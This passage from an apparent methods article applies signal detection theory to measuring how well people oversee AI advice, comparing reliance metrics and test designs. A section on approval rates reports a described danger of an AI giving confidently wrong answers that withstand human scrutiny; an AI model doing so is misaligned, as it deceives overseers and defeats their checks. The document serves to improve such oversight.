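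Researchers can make the opposite mistake when they choose the cases. Schemmer and colleagues gave participants an adviser that was 86% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, but picked the 16 test reviews so that it mislabeled exactly half of the fake ones and half of the genuine ones. Participants who saw only the labels switched to correct advice in 30% of the cases where their first answer had been wrong, which Schemmer and colleagues describe as severe under-reliance. But the labels on the test reviews carried no information, so it was best to ignore them. Participants could not have known that, because nobody had told them how accurate the adviser was, in general or on the test.

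### How costs and base rates move the target

The same rater and the same adviser call for very different behaviour when the stakes or the batch change.

| Situation | Best c, no advice | Best c after "faulty" | Best c after "sound" | H | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half faulty, equal costs | 0 | −1.65 | +1.65 | 86% | 14% |
| Half faulty, a miss costs ten times as much | −2.20 | −3.85 | −0.54 | 98% | 58% |
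| A tenth faulty, equal costs | +2.09 | +0.44 | +3.75 | 45% | 3% |
| A tenth faulty, a miss costs ten times as much | −0.10 | −1.75 | +1.55 | 86% | 15% |

In the second row, the rater should reject almost everything the adviser flags and still lean towards rejecting items it labels "sound". They overrule 51% of its correct "sound" labels, which the common definition counts as under-reliance. Their accuracy is only 70%, no better than the unaided rater's in the original example. But if a false alarm counts as a loss of one unit, their loss is 398 units per 1,000 items, compared with 825 for copying the adviser, 500 for rejecting everything, and 493 for using the best threshold without advice.

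In the third row, a flagged item is only 39% likely to be faulty, because most items are sound and they produce most of the flags. The best rater overrules 69% of the flags and is right 92% of the time, compared with 85% for a copier. In the last row, the effects of the costs and the base rate nearly cancel, so the thresholds return almost to their starting values.

The gap between the two thresholds is 3.31 in every row. It depends on the adviser's hit and false-alarm rates and the rater's d', while the costs and base rate move both thresholds by the same amount. The d' calculated from H and F falls from 2.13 in the first row to 1.82 in the second, even though the rater's own d' and the adviser are the same. A rater with two thresholds does not stay on a single equal-width ROC curve, so an evaluator should be cautious about small differences in aided d' between tests with different costs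 or base rates.

### Should overseers keep a fixed standard?

An overseer who approves doubtful work because an AI approved it may seem to have stopped checking. On this view, the overseer should apply the same test to every item, whatever label the AI gave it.

In one sense the rater's standard already stays the same. When both kinds of error are equally bad, the rater with two thresholds rejects any item that is more likely than not to be faulty, whether or not it is flagged. The flag changes how much of the evidence has to come from the rater's own inspection. A rater who always required the same evidence from inspection would be ignoring the adviser, and in the example would score 70% instead of 85.7%. Meyer and Kuchar cite a general result that letting the final decision-maker see an earlier verdict is always at least as good as combining separate verdicts afterwards, provided that everyone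 uses the information optimally. A fixed standard for inspection is therefore wrong when the goal is the most accurate final verdict and the adviser is well understood. It is right, or nearly right, when the verdict has another use or the adviser's accuracy is in doubt.

One such case is a verdict that must serve as an independent check. If someone later combines the rater's verdict with the adviser's label, and the rater has already used that label, the label counts twice. The problem is worse if the verdicts are meant to audit the adviser. Working alone, the 70% rater agrees with the adviser on 640 of 1,000 items. An auditor who knows the rater's accuracy and can assume independent errors can work back from this to the adviser's true accuracy of 85%. The best advised rater agrees with the adviser on 968 items, which an auditor could easily mistake for an adviser accuracy of 97%.

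When misses matter most, separate checks can work nearly as well as showing the rater the AI's labels. Suppose the rater keeps a criterion of zero and never sees the labels, and the organisation rejects any item that either the rater or the AI rejects. Together they catch 95.5% of the faults and reject 40.5% of the sound items. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the total loss is 428 units per 1,000 items, about 7% more than the best advised rater's 398.

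A fixed standard also protects against an adviser that fails on many items at once. An average accuracy of 85% could mean 90% on nine batches out of ten and 40% on the tenth. A rater who follows the labels, with thresholds of −1.65 and +1.65, still averages 85.7% but scores only 47% on the bad batch. A rater who ignored the adviser would score 70% on that batch and would have a clear warning, because their agreement with the adviser would fall from 66% to 46%. For the rater who follows the labels, agreement falls only from 97% to 92%. If one very bad batch does more harm than the same number of errors spread over ten, the fixed standard's lower average may be worth accepting. The organisation could also have raters judge a sample of every batch before they see the labels, which would provide the warning with a smaller loss of accuracy.

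In the last case, the rater doesn't know how accurate the adviser is. A rater who sets thresholds for an 85% adviser when it is right only 60% of the time will score 64%, which is worse than working alone. Those thresholds improve on working alone only if the adviser is right at least two-thirds of the time. Meyer and Kuchar find that over-trusting a weak aid can make a person perform worse than they would unaided, while under-trusting it only forgoes a small benefit. With a strong aid, the larger danger is trusting it too little.

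However, being unsure of an adviser's accuracy does not by itself justify ignoring its advice. If its accuracy is equally likely to be 95% or 55%, its label on a single item has a 75% chance of being right, the average of the two, and the best thresholds are about −1.05 and +1.05. The case for staying near the unaided threshold is strongest when nobody can estimate even that average, for instance because the adviser has changed since its last test or the work is of a new kind. The rater should then wait until someone has scored the adviser on items with known answers.

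## What the common reliance metrics respond to

Published experiments usually report simple metrics, such as how often people followed the advice, how often their final verdicts were right, or how often they accepted wrong advice. They seldom compare an overseer with an ideal rater. An evaluator can calculate nearly all of the simple metrics from three numbers: the hit rate H, the false-alarm rate F, and q, the share of advice that is correct. For most of this section, the signal is correct advice and the positive response is accepting it, so H and F are the shares of correct and wrong advice that people accept. All three numbers depend on whether the evaluator uses advice scoring or disagreement scoring. In the running example, q is 85% across all items but only 71% across the disagreements (255 of 360).

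| Metric | Formula | Scoring | Studies, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | q × H + (1 − q) × F | Advice | 8 |
| Switch fraction | q × H + (1 − q) × F | Disagreement | 8 |
| Weight of advice | (final − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate) | Numerical estimates | 1 |
| Final accuracy | q × H + (1 − q) × (1 − F) | Advice | 16 |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | q × H + (1 − q) × (1 − F) | Disagreement | 5 |
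| Over-reliance | F, or (1 − q) × F | Either | 13 |
| Under-reliance | 1 − H, or q × (1 − H) | Either | 8 |
| RAIR | H | Disagreement | 10 |
| RSR | 1 − F | Disagreement | 9 |
| Precision | q × H / [q × H + (1 − q) × F] | Either | none |
| F1 | 2 × q × H / [q + q × H + (1 − q) × F] | Either | none |
| Balanced accuracy | ½ × [H + (1 − F)] | Either | none |
| Youden's index | H − F | Either | none |

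The last column shows how many of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed reported each metric. The formulas for accuracy and RSR hold only when there are two possible answers, because only then does rejecting a wrong answer mean giving the right one.

Raees and Papangelis classify agreement and switching as measures of reliance. They classify over-reliance, under-reliance, RAIR and RSR as measures of appropriate reliance, because these four depend on whether the advice was correct. This division does not match the one between criterion and discrimination. Over-reliance depends on whether the advice was correct, but it also falls whenever people become less willing to accept advice, whether or not it is correct.

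### One level of discrimination, three criteria

The table below shows three overseers under disagreement scoring. All have a d' of 1, and the advice is right in 70% of the disagreements. The overseers differ only in how much evidence they need before they accept the advice.

| Metric | c = +0.5 | c = 0 | c = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance (switch fraction) | 40% | 58% | 74% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 69% | 74% |
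| Over-reliance (F) | 16% | 31% | 50% |
| Under-reliance (1 − H) | 50% | 31% | 16% |
| RAIR | 50% | 69% | 84% |
| RSR | 84% | 69% | 50% |
| Precision | 88% | 84% | 80% |
| F1 | 64% | 76% | 82% |
| Balanced accuracy | 67% | 69% | 67% |
| Youden's index | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

Accuracy rises by 14 points from left to right, with no gain in discrimination. This is a real improvement, since the overseer on the right makes 14 fewer wrong verdicts per 100 disagreements. But an evaluator who saw it after adding explanations to the advice might conclude that the explanations had taught people to spot bad advice, even though telling people to trust the adviser more could have had the same effect.

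From right to left, over-reliance falls from 50% to 16% because the overseer rejects more of the AI's outputs, both correct and incorrect. Accuracy also falls, from 74% to 60%.

Some published falls in over-reliance could reflect people accepting less advice overall. Of the 13 studies that reported over-reliance, five did not report under-reliance. One of the five was a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on cognitive forcing, which makes people put in some effort before they can accept advice. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the interventions that improve appropriate reliance, but the metrics they record for that experiment do not include under-reliance, RAIR or RSR. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* describes cognitive forcing as adding a burden to accepting advice, which could easily make people accept less of it, good or bad. Cognitive forcing may also have helped people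 tell good advice from bad, but a fall in over-reliance is not enough to show that.

### Metrics that follow acceptance

The agreement fraction and the switch fraction both measure how much advice people accept, whether or not it is right. *Explain To Decide*, a 2023 review, notes that earlier research aimed to get people to follow advice more, and these metrics suit that aim. The focus moved as imperfect advisers became more widely used.

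The agreement fraction also includes agreement that the advice did not cause. In the running example, a rater who never reads the advice still agrees with 64% of it. The switch fraction leaves such cases out.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) shows that the agreement fraction and the switch fraction can stay nearly constant while people follow the AI more often in the wrong cases. Participants in its experiment answered logic questions with four options, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The AI was right on four of the six questions in each batch. Between two batches, some participants took a tutorial that showed them their mistakes. Among those who took it and had underestimated their score on the first batch, the agreement fraction went from 0.68 to 0.70 and the switch fraction from 0.47 to 0.48, but RAIR fell from 0.68 to 0.45, RSR from 0.72 to 0.30 and accuracy from 73%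 to 55%.

The tutorial may not have caused all of this decline. The researchers sorted participants by comparing their first-batch scores with their own guesses of those scores, so this group probably included people who had been lucky on the first batch and would have done worse on the second anyway. For the same reason, some of the improvement among participants who had overestimated themselves may not be due to the tutorial. But agreement and switching would not have shown a change in either group.

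Weight of advice applies to numerical estimates. If someone first guesses 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 50, the weight is 0.5, whether the true value is 40 or 60. In a yes-or-no task, each disagreement has a weight of 1 if the person switches and 0 otherwise, so the average weight is the switch fraction. An evaluator could make weight of advice more informative by averaging separately over cases where the advice was closer to the truth than the first estimate and cases where it was further away. The two averages would be rough counterparts of H and F.

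A measure of acceptance is also useful when it can be compared with a target, such as Guo and colleagues' ideal switch fraction, which is 91% in the running example.

### Metrics that give half of a pair

Over-reliance and RSR depend on F, while under-reliance and RAIR depend on H. Either rate alone is compatible with any level of discrimination. For example, an overseer with a RAIR of 84% and an RSR of 16% has a d' of 0 and cannot tell right advice from wrong. With the same RAIR, an RSR of 50% gives a d' of 1, and an RSR of 84% gives a d' of 2.

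Another difficulty is that researchers calculate "over-reliance" in several ways. In the running example, one rater switches to the adviser's label on a random half of the disagreements. This rater ends up agreeing with 65% of the wrong labels, which is the over-reliance rate under the common definition. The rate is 50% if we count only the wrong labels that the rater first disagreed with. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides the number of right first answers that people changed to wrong ones by the total number of disagreements, which gives 15%. Schoeffer and colleagues instead compare the overall acceptance rate with the adviser's accuracy. The rater accepts 82% of the labels from an adviser that is right 85% of the time, so by their definition this rater under-relies.

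The version of over-reliance that divides by all disagreements also depends on the quality of the adviser. An overseer who accepts half of all wrong advice scores 15% when the advice is wrong in 30% of disagreements and 5% when it is wrong in 10%.

Another problem with the common definition is that it counts people as over-relying if they start out wrong, see wrong advice and stay wrong, even though the advice changed nothing. Raees and Papangelis show this by listing the eight possible combinations of right or wrong first answers, advice and final answers. Guo and colleagues object that the definition also gives every mistake the same weight. Accepting wrong advice is a smaller error when the AI was about as likely as the person to be right than when it was much less likely.

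Precision, the share of accepted advice that is right, also needs to be paired with a second metric, usually H, which machine-learning researchers call recall. Precision rises when an overseer becomes more reluctant to accept advice. It also depends heavily on q, because someone who accepts advice at random has a precision of q.

Schoeffer and colleagues re-analysed earlier experiments. In one, on interactive explanations, 66.8% of the advice that people accepted was right. In another, on explanations and fairness, 63.9% was right. The researchers call these ratios comparable, but the AI was right 67.4% of the time in the first experiment and 57.1% in the second, so the first group did slightly worse than random acceptance and the second did better. Converting their figures into H and F shows that the first group accepted 85% of right advice and 87% of wrong advice, for a d' of about −0.1,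 while the second accepted 67% and 50%, for a d' of about 0.4.

F1 combines precision and recall and leaves out correct rejections. In the table of three overseers, it rises from 64% to 82% as acceptance rises, and an overseer who accepted everything would score slightly higher than any of the three. F1 also depends on what counts as the signal. If the signal is wrong advice and the positive response is to reject it, the same three overseers have F1 scores of 56%, 57% and 53%.

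### What RAIR and RSR show together

Schemmer and colleagues proposed RAIR and RSR in 2023 as two dimensions of one concept. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) writes both as ratios of counts. Among cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right, RAIR is the fraction in which the person ended up right. RSR is the same fraction among cases in which the first answer was right and the advice was wrong.

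In a task with two possible answers, every disagreement belongs to exactly one of these denominators, because one side must be right. RAIR is therefore H, and RSR is 1 − F. Since z(1 − F) is the same as −z(F), the formulas for sensitivity and criterion become

d' = z(RAIR) + z(RSR)

c = ½ × [z(RSR) − z(RAIR)]

An overseer with a RAIR of 84% and an RSR of 50% has a d' of 0.99 and a c of −0.50. If an intervention raises RAIR and lowers RSR by a similar amount, it has mostly moved the criterion. If it raises both, discrimination has improved. If one rises and the other doesn't change, both discrimination and the criterion have changed. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports that in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, explanations raised the rate at which people adopted correct advice without lowering the rate at which they overrode wrong advice. Taken at face value, this means that explanations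 improved discrimination and also made people more willing to accept advice, although a small fall in RSR could have gone undetected.

In the review by Raees and Papangelis, all nine studies that reported RSR also reported RAIR, and all eight that reported under-reliance also reported over-reliance. One study reported all four measures, so 16 of the 22 studies reported at least one complete pair. A reader can calculate d' and c from either pair if the task has two possible answers and the paper makes its denominators clear.

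The denominators can be small. RSR, for example, uses only the cases where the adviser was wrong and the person's first answer was right, and a good adviser is seldom wrong. In *Knowing About Knowing*, each batch contained two pieces of wrong advice, so a participant's RSR for a batch was based on at most two decisions. The standard deviation of RSR across participants was above 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

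When a task has more than two possible answers, RAIR and RSR no longer determine F and d', because the first answer and the advice can differ and both be wrong, and neither metric covers those cases. Suppose that in 100 disagreements the advice is right in 55, the first answer is right in 25 and both are wrong in 20. Suppose also that RAIR and RSR are both 60%, and that people who abandon a right first answer always take the advice. They then accept wrong advice in 10 of the 25 cases where they started out right. If they reject the advice in all 20 cases where both are wrong, F is 22% and d' is 1.0. If they accept it in all 20, F is 67% and d' is −0.2.

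An evaluator with a task of this kind should therefore report how often people accept the advice when both it and their first answer are wrong. The formula for accuracy also needs a term for people who reject wrong advice and find the right answer themselves. RSR also falls when a person switches from a right first answer to a third option, even though they did not follow the advice.

### Metrics that resist a shift in the criterion

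Youden's index, which comes from medical testing, changes much less than the other metrics when the criterion moves. In the table it rises from 0.34 to 0.38 and then returns to 0.34. Balanced accuracy carries the same information on a different scale. Neither depends on q. An overseer who accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero on Youden's index and 50% on balanced accuracy.

Youden's index only partly resists shifts in the criterion. With d' still at 1, it falls to 0.14 when c reaches +1.5 or −1.5, so an extreme criterion can look like poor discrimination. Raters with the same index can also differ in d'. Raters A and B from the first section both have an index of 0.34 and a d' of 0.99, while the rater who rejected 98% of faulty items and 64% of sound ones has the same index but a d' of 1.70. Only d' is unaffected by the criterion across its whole range, and only if the equal-width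 bell curves fit the data.

Final accuracy is the same as balanced accuracy when exactly half of the advice is right, and its resistance weakens as q moves away from a half. Schoeffer and colleagues work out the extreme case of a person who cannot tell right advice from wrong. Such a person accepts the same share, A, of each, and has an expected accuracy of

accuracy = (1 − q) + (2q − 1) × A

If the advice is right 70% of the time, every ten points of extra acceptance add four points of accuracy. If it is right 85% of the time, they add seven. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants judged used-car prices with advice that was right 75% of the time, and some also saw separate assessments based on the photos and on the specifications. When the two assessments agreed, showing them made people follow the advice more, even though agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right.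 At 75%, every ten points of such indiscriminate acceptance would add five points of accuracy.

*Beyond AI advice* models advice-taking with a discrimination parameter and a bias parameter. It finds that a readiness to accept advice improves accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can reduce accuracy when the person is more accurate. In a task with two answers, the AI is right in more than half of disagreements (q > 1/2) exactly when it is more accurate than the person overall.

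Opposite behaviours can also produce the same accuracy. In a hypothetical example from Schoeffer and colleagues, the AI is right 70% of the time, and people who cannot tell when it is wrong accept half of its advice, so they are right 50% of the time. Two interventions each raise their accuracy to 60%. Under the first, people accept only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. Under the second, they accept 90%, including all of the wrong advice. In the terms used here, the first intervention results in an H of 43% and an F of zero, and the second in an H of 86% and an F of 100%.

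To separate such cases, Schoeffer and colleagues propose a score for the quality of reliance, Q. It is 1 if accuracy is as high as the person's level of acceptance allows and 0 if it is as low as that level allows. Q ranks people by discrimination only when they accept equal shares of the same advice, because for acceptance between 1 − q and q, the formula simplifies to 1 − F. The three overseers in the table would have Q scores of 0.84, 0.69 and 0.57, from left to right, despite their equal d'. If the advice is right 70% of the time, a person with no discrimination would score 0.70 by accepting 30% of it and 0.30 by accepting 70%.

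Q depends on the AI's accuracy at high levels of acceptance, although Schoeffer and colleagues describe it as independent of accuracy, which would make it suitable for comparing experiments. At those levels, Q is the share of rejections that are correct, so someone who rejects at random scores 1 − q, the AI's error rate. Schoeffer and colleagues report a Q of 0.29 for the experiment on interactive explanations and 0.53 for the one on fairness. Random rejection would have scored 0.33 and 0.43, so part of the gap comes from the difference in the AIs' accuracy. Participants in the fairness experiment still discriminated better, with a d' of 0.4 compared with −0.1.

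### When accuracy or cost is the right measure

Accuracy is still a useful metric, because an organisation that uses the verdicts usually cares about how many are wrong, or what the mistakes cost, and may not mind whether an improvement came from better discrimination or a better criterion. Accuracy also requires no assumption about bell curves and works with any number of answers. An organisation that knows the cost of each kind of error can use the total cost instead, which is the best single figure for choosing between two ways of presenting advice to the same people on the same kind of work.

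Accuracy alone stops being enough when conditions change. When the advice is right in 70% of disagreements, the overseer at c = −0.5 scores 74% and the one at c = +0.5 scores 60%. If a new kind of work lowers that share to 40% and neither overseer adjusts, the first scores 64% and the second 70%. Readers could calculate both results from H and F, whereas an evaluator who reported only the original accuracy would have recommended the wrong overseer for the new work.

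The remedy also depends on which quantity is at fault. Guo and colleagues point out that people may have different reasons for misjudging how likely the AI is to be right. If they don't know how accurate it is in general, an organisation could tell them its measured accuracy. If they can't judge individual cases, better explanations might help. Someone who knows only that accuracy is too low can't tell which remedy to try.

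### Catch rates, debate scores and approval rates

Research on overseeing advanced AI uses scores with other names but similar weaknesses. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plans for preventing severe harm in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They expect supervision to become harder as AI systems become more capable than their overseers, so their approach uses AI to help with oversight. Researchers need to score the overseers' verdicts to find out whether this help works, and the scores that are easiest to collect mix discrimination with bias.

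In a critique study, an AI writes criticisms of a piece of work, and the evaluator counts how many flaws overseers find with and without the criticisms. Under item scoring, this count is the hit rate, so it can rise simply because critiques make people more suspicious. If the hit rate rises from 50% to 69%, the evaluator could truthfully report that overseers found 38% more flaws, but if false alarms also rose from 16% to 31%, d' is still 1. The hit rate can also stay the same while false alarms rise sharply, as happened in the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues.

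A false-alarm rate is hard to define for a long essay or program, because nobody can count the places where there is no flaw. One solution is to report the catch rate together with precision, the share of reported flaws that are real. A critic that lists every faint suspicion will tend to raise the catch rate and lower precision. The other solution is to include some complete pieces of work that experts have checked and found sound, and count how many the overseers reject. Both solutions require a standard for what counts as a flaw. Raees and Papangelis note that most reliance metrics come from classification tasks with a fixed right answer, which generated text often lacks.

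In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. If the evaluator makes the first speaker right in half of the debates, the judge's accuracy is a form of balanced accuracy, and a preference for the first speaker has a limited effect on it. At a d' of 1, a preference of half a unit lowers accuracy from 69% to 67%. Accuracy does not give a fair comparison between debate and a single AI adviser that chooses its own answer. If that adviser is right 85% of the time, a judge who always believes it scores 85%, whereas a debate judge who cannot tell which side is right scores 50%. To make the comparison fair, the evaluator can assign the single adviser the wrong answer in half of the cases and report H and F for both arrangements.

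Human approval rates are the weakest of these scores, because they measure acceptance alone. If b is the share of outputs that are faulty, and H and F are the shares of faulty and sound outputs that overseers reject, then

approval rate = b × (1 − H) + (1 − b) × (1 − F)

Suppose half of a model's outputs are faulty at first, and overseers reject 70% of the faulty ones and 30% of the sound ones, so they approve 50% of all outputs. After further training, they approve 60%. Each row below shows one way that rise could happen.

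| What changed | Share faulty | Faulty outputs rejected | Sound outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work improved | 25% | 70% | 30% |
| Overseers became more lenient | 50% | 59% | 21% |
| Faults became harder to notice | 50% | 50% | 30% |

In the second row d' is still 1.05, but in the third it halves to 0.52. The third row resembles a danger that Shah and colleagues describe, in which an AI gives confident answers that withstand human scrutiny although it knows they are wrong. A developer who trains a model on approvals would reward that change as much as a real improvement. To tell the three rows apart, the evaluator has to mix in outputs that experts have already checked and count approvals of sound and faulty ones separately.

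## Designing an evaluation that can tell the two apart

To calculate d' and c, an evaluator needs verdicts on items known to be faulty and items known to be sound. Most design choices concern where those items come from, what raters see alongside them and how many verdicts to collect.

### Items with trusted labels

An error in either label distorts the result, yet evaluators tend to check the faulty items carefully and assume that the rest are sound. Suppose a rater rejects 80% of faulty items and 20% of sound ones, for a d' of 1.68. If 5% of the labels of each kind are wrong, the rater will seem to reject 77% and 23%, and the measured d' will be 1.48. The labels should also come from a source unlike the adviser, because a similar model will share some of the adviser's mistakes, and a rater who copies those mistakes will be marked correct.

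Planting faults makes the "faulty" labels certain. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six Python tasks each, to complete with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, code with a "silent" defect that passed the automatic checks in two, and code that visibly failed the checks in the other two. Participants fixed the silent defect 8% of the time in one task and 75% of the time in another. The choice of planted faults therefore largely determines the catch rate. Aided and unaided raters can still be compared if both see the same faults, but the level of d' is a poor guide to performance on other work.

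Natural faults represent real work better than planted ones, but the evaluator knows only about the ones somebody has found, so the subtlest faults end up among the "sound" items. One compromise is to model planted faults on errors that experts found through slow, independent checking. The evaluator must then give the adviser the altered version of each item, or the advice will be about a version the rater never saw.

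Testing the effect of advice also requires enough cases in which the advice is wrong. In the running example, the rater is right 70% of the time and the adviser 85%, so the rater's first answer is right and the advice wrong in only 105 of 1,000 judgments. Collecting 50 such cases therefore takes about 480 judgments. If a tenth of the items are faulty, the adviser wrongly passes only 15 faulty items in every 1,000 items checked.

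Adding extra wrong advice would fill these gaps, but it changes how people treat the adviser. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people did a diagram-drawing task with an AI whose error rate was set at 10%, 30% or 50%, and those who saw more errors used the AI less. An evaluator who adds wrong advice should tell raters how accurate the adviser will be in the test, and should apply the results only to an adviser of that accuracy. Keeping the natural mix of right and wrong advice and recruiting more raters avoids the problem but costs more.

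### What raters see, and in what order

To isolate the effect of advice, the evaluator should randomly assign raters to work with or without it on the same items. The unaided group is the baseline for both item scoring and advice scoring. Testing each rater in both conditions requires fewer raters because differences between people cancel out. In that design, half the raters should start with advice and half without it, so that practice favours neither condition.

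Recording each rater's answer before they see the AI's advice provides an individual baseline, which the evaluator needs to calculate RAIR, RSR or the switch fraction. People answered first in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and saw the advice from the start in four, some of which used both procedures. But asking for a first answer changes the task, because the rater has to inspect the item and may then be reluctant to change their answer.

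Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, had participants search mammograms for rare cancers and showed them the computer's marks either immediately or after they had searched the image. Those who searched first missed fewer cancers overall and raised no more false alarms, which suggests better discrimination. So if a tool will show its advice immediately in practice, a test that collects answers before showing the advice may overstate how well its users will perform. When Kunar showed the marks only on request, participants seldom asked for them.

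Raters can also say how sure they are. Suppose they sort 100 faulty and 100 sound items into four grades, from "surely faulty" to "surely sound". The faulty items split 50, 19, 15 and 16 across the grades, and the sound ones 16, 15, 19 and 50. Counting only the first grade as a rejection gives an H of 50% and an F of 16%. Counting the first two gives 69% and 31%, and counting the first three gives 84% and 50%. The evaluator now has three points on the ROC curve instead of one. Here d' is 0.99 at every cut-off, as it should be if the two bell curves are equally wide. If d' rose or fell steadily across the cut-offs, the equal-width formulas would not fit. The evaluator still needs the plain verdict, because c in practice depends on where raters divide rejection from approval.

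Asking for graded answers helps only if people's confidence follows the quality of their work. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants who handed in code with an unfixed silent defect rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from 290 people who labelled images of blood cells as cancerous or not. Individuals missed about as many cancerous cells whether they gave a probability or a yes-or-no answer. But in the groups that saw few cancerous cells, when the researchers combined nine people's answers per image, averaging probabilities produced far fewer misses than counting votes.

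Raters set their criterion partly by how bad they think each kind of mistake is, so the evaluator should tell them. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the payment can reflect that, for example by deducting £1 from a bonus for each miss and 10p for each false alarm. A bonus for accuracy alone treats the two as equally bad. Payment can also affect how well people look for rare targets, and *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that reward reduces the tendency to miss them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a related analysis by Bastani and Cachon, in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate. Every group should get the same payments and instructions, because *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2024) found that information given before the checking began changed how well people detected errors.

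Raters also change with practice. Participants in the Python experiment fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first results. Dissanayake and colleagues did not count needless changes to correct code, so the participants may have become more discerning or only more suspicious. Any suspicion may have worn off quickly, since participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. An evaluator should therefore calculate H and F separately for early and late blocks, and retest some raters on new items after they have used the tool for a while. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have seldom studied how reliance develops over time.

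### When faults are rare

In many evaluations, half the items are faulty, but in real work the share may be one in fifty or lower. Research on visual search suggests that this difference affects how many faults people miss. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that in the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, cutting the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%.

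Most of this effect comes from the criterion, c. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, observers required more evidence before reporting one, a difference of 1.80 standard deviations (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14). The difference in d' was 0.13 and not statistically significant. Both figures are standardised effect sizes, so 1.80 is not the rise in c itself. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average may be too high.

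The effect also occurs among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's screening workload over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancers rare. Radiologists missed a much larger share of these cancers in routine work than when they reread the same cases in a session where cancer was common.

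A higher criterion can be correct, because the best criterion rises when faults are rare. On the labelling platform that Epping and colleagues studied, a fifth of the cells were cancerous. People who received feedback on a similar mix missed 35–40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the others. The midpoints of those ranges give a d' of about 1.47 and a c of +0.42. If both errors were equally harmful, the best c would be +0.94, which would mean these people reported cancer too readily. If a miss were ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the best c would be −0.62, which would mean they were far too reluctant to report it.

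Adding raters does not remove a bias they share. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues re-analysed, individuals missed 51% of cancerous cells when only a tenth of the cells were cancerous, and a majority vote of seven people missed even more.

An evaluator's own test items can also shift the criterion. On the platform, a third of the images had known answers and came with feedback. For some groups, Epping and colleagues made half of these known images cancerous but kept the share of cancerous images among the rest at 20%. Those groups missed fewer cancers among the remaining images and raised more false alarms.

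Planted faults may also make raters better at spotting one kind of fault in particular. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had people search for two rare letters and added extra displays, 80% of which contained the same letter. Detection of that letter in the ordinary displays rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which was not a significant change. False alarms stayed below 2% throughout. In a related experiment, eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the more common target. By contrast, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work in which bursts of frequent targets raised both hits and false alarms.

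AI overseers and people who check AI work may not shift in the same way. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when observers learned after every trial whether they had been right. In some classification tasks without feedback, the shift reverses, and people broaden a category to include doubtful cases as it becomes rare. People who check AI work often never learn whether their verdicts were right. They may also read long documents or programs, where the rarity of faults could lead them to stop looking too soon. They would then miss faults they never reached, and d' could fall as well.

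Direct tests in AI oversight are scarce. Anthis and colleagues varied the AI's error rate but measured how much people used the AI, not how well they caught its errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told evaluators that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", which is closer to normal use than a model that is wrong half the time. The oversight methods they tested gave no overall advantage. In one study, showing arguments for both answers improved accuracy where the model was wrong, but separating discrimination from bias also requires the accuracy where the model was right.

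*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) tests whether a language model stops noticing failures as they become rarer. The hypothesis comes from research on human vigilance, but the paper does not claim that the cause is the same in models. The tested model encounters the failures itself, with no separate overseer. An AI overseer that judges each item in a fresh session cannot learn from the batch that faults are rare, though it may learn this from its instructions.

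A test in which half the items are faulty can therefore give a fair estimate of d' and a misleading one of c. Suppose raters have a d' of 1.5 and a c of zero in the test, so they catch 77% of faults and reject 23% of sound items. If their c rises to +0.75 in real work, they will catch 50% of faults and reject 7% of sound items. Their miss rate will more than double, from 23% to 50%, although their discrimination has not changed.

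The evaluator can measure c separately by planting a few faults in ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. This is slow because faults must stay rare. If 2% of ordinary items are faulty and planting must not raise the share above 3%, then 50 planted faults have to be spread over about 4,850 ordinary items.

### How many judgments to collect

Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, give a standard approximation for the uncertainty in d':

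variance of d' ≈ H(1 − H) / [N₁ × φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [N₂ × φ(z(F))²]

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of judgments on faulty and sound items, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve at the given point. The standard error is the square root of the variance. When H is 80% and F is 20%, each term of the variance is 2.04 divided by its number of judgments.

| Judgments of each kind | Standard error of d' | 95% interval for d' | Standard error of c |
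|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | ±1.8 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.29 | ±0.56 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 0.14 | ±0.28 | 0.07 |
| 710 | 0.08 | ±0.15 | 0.04 |

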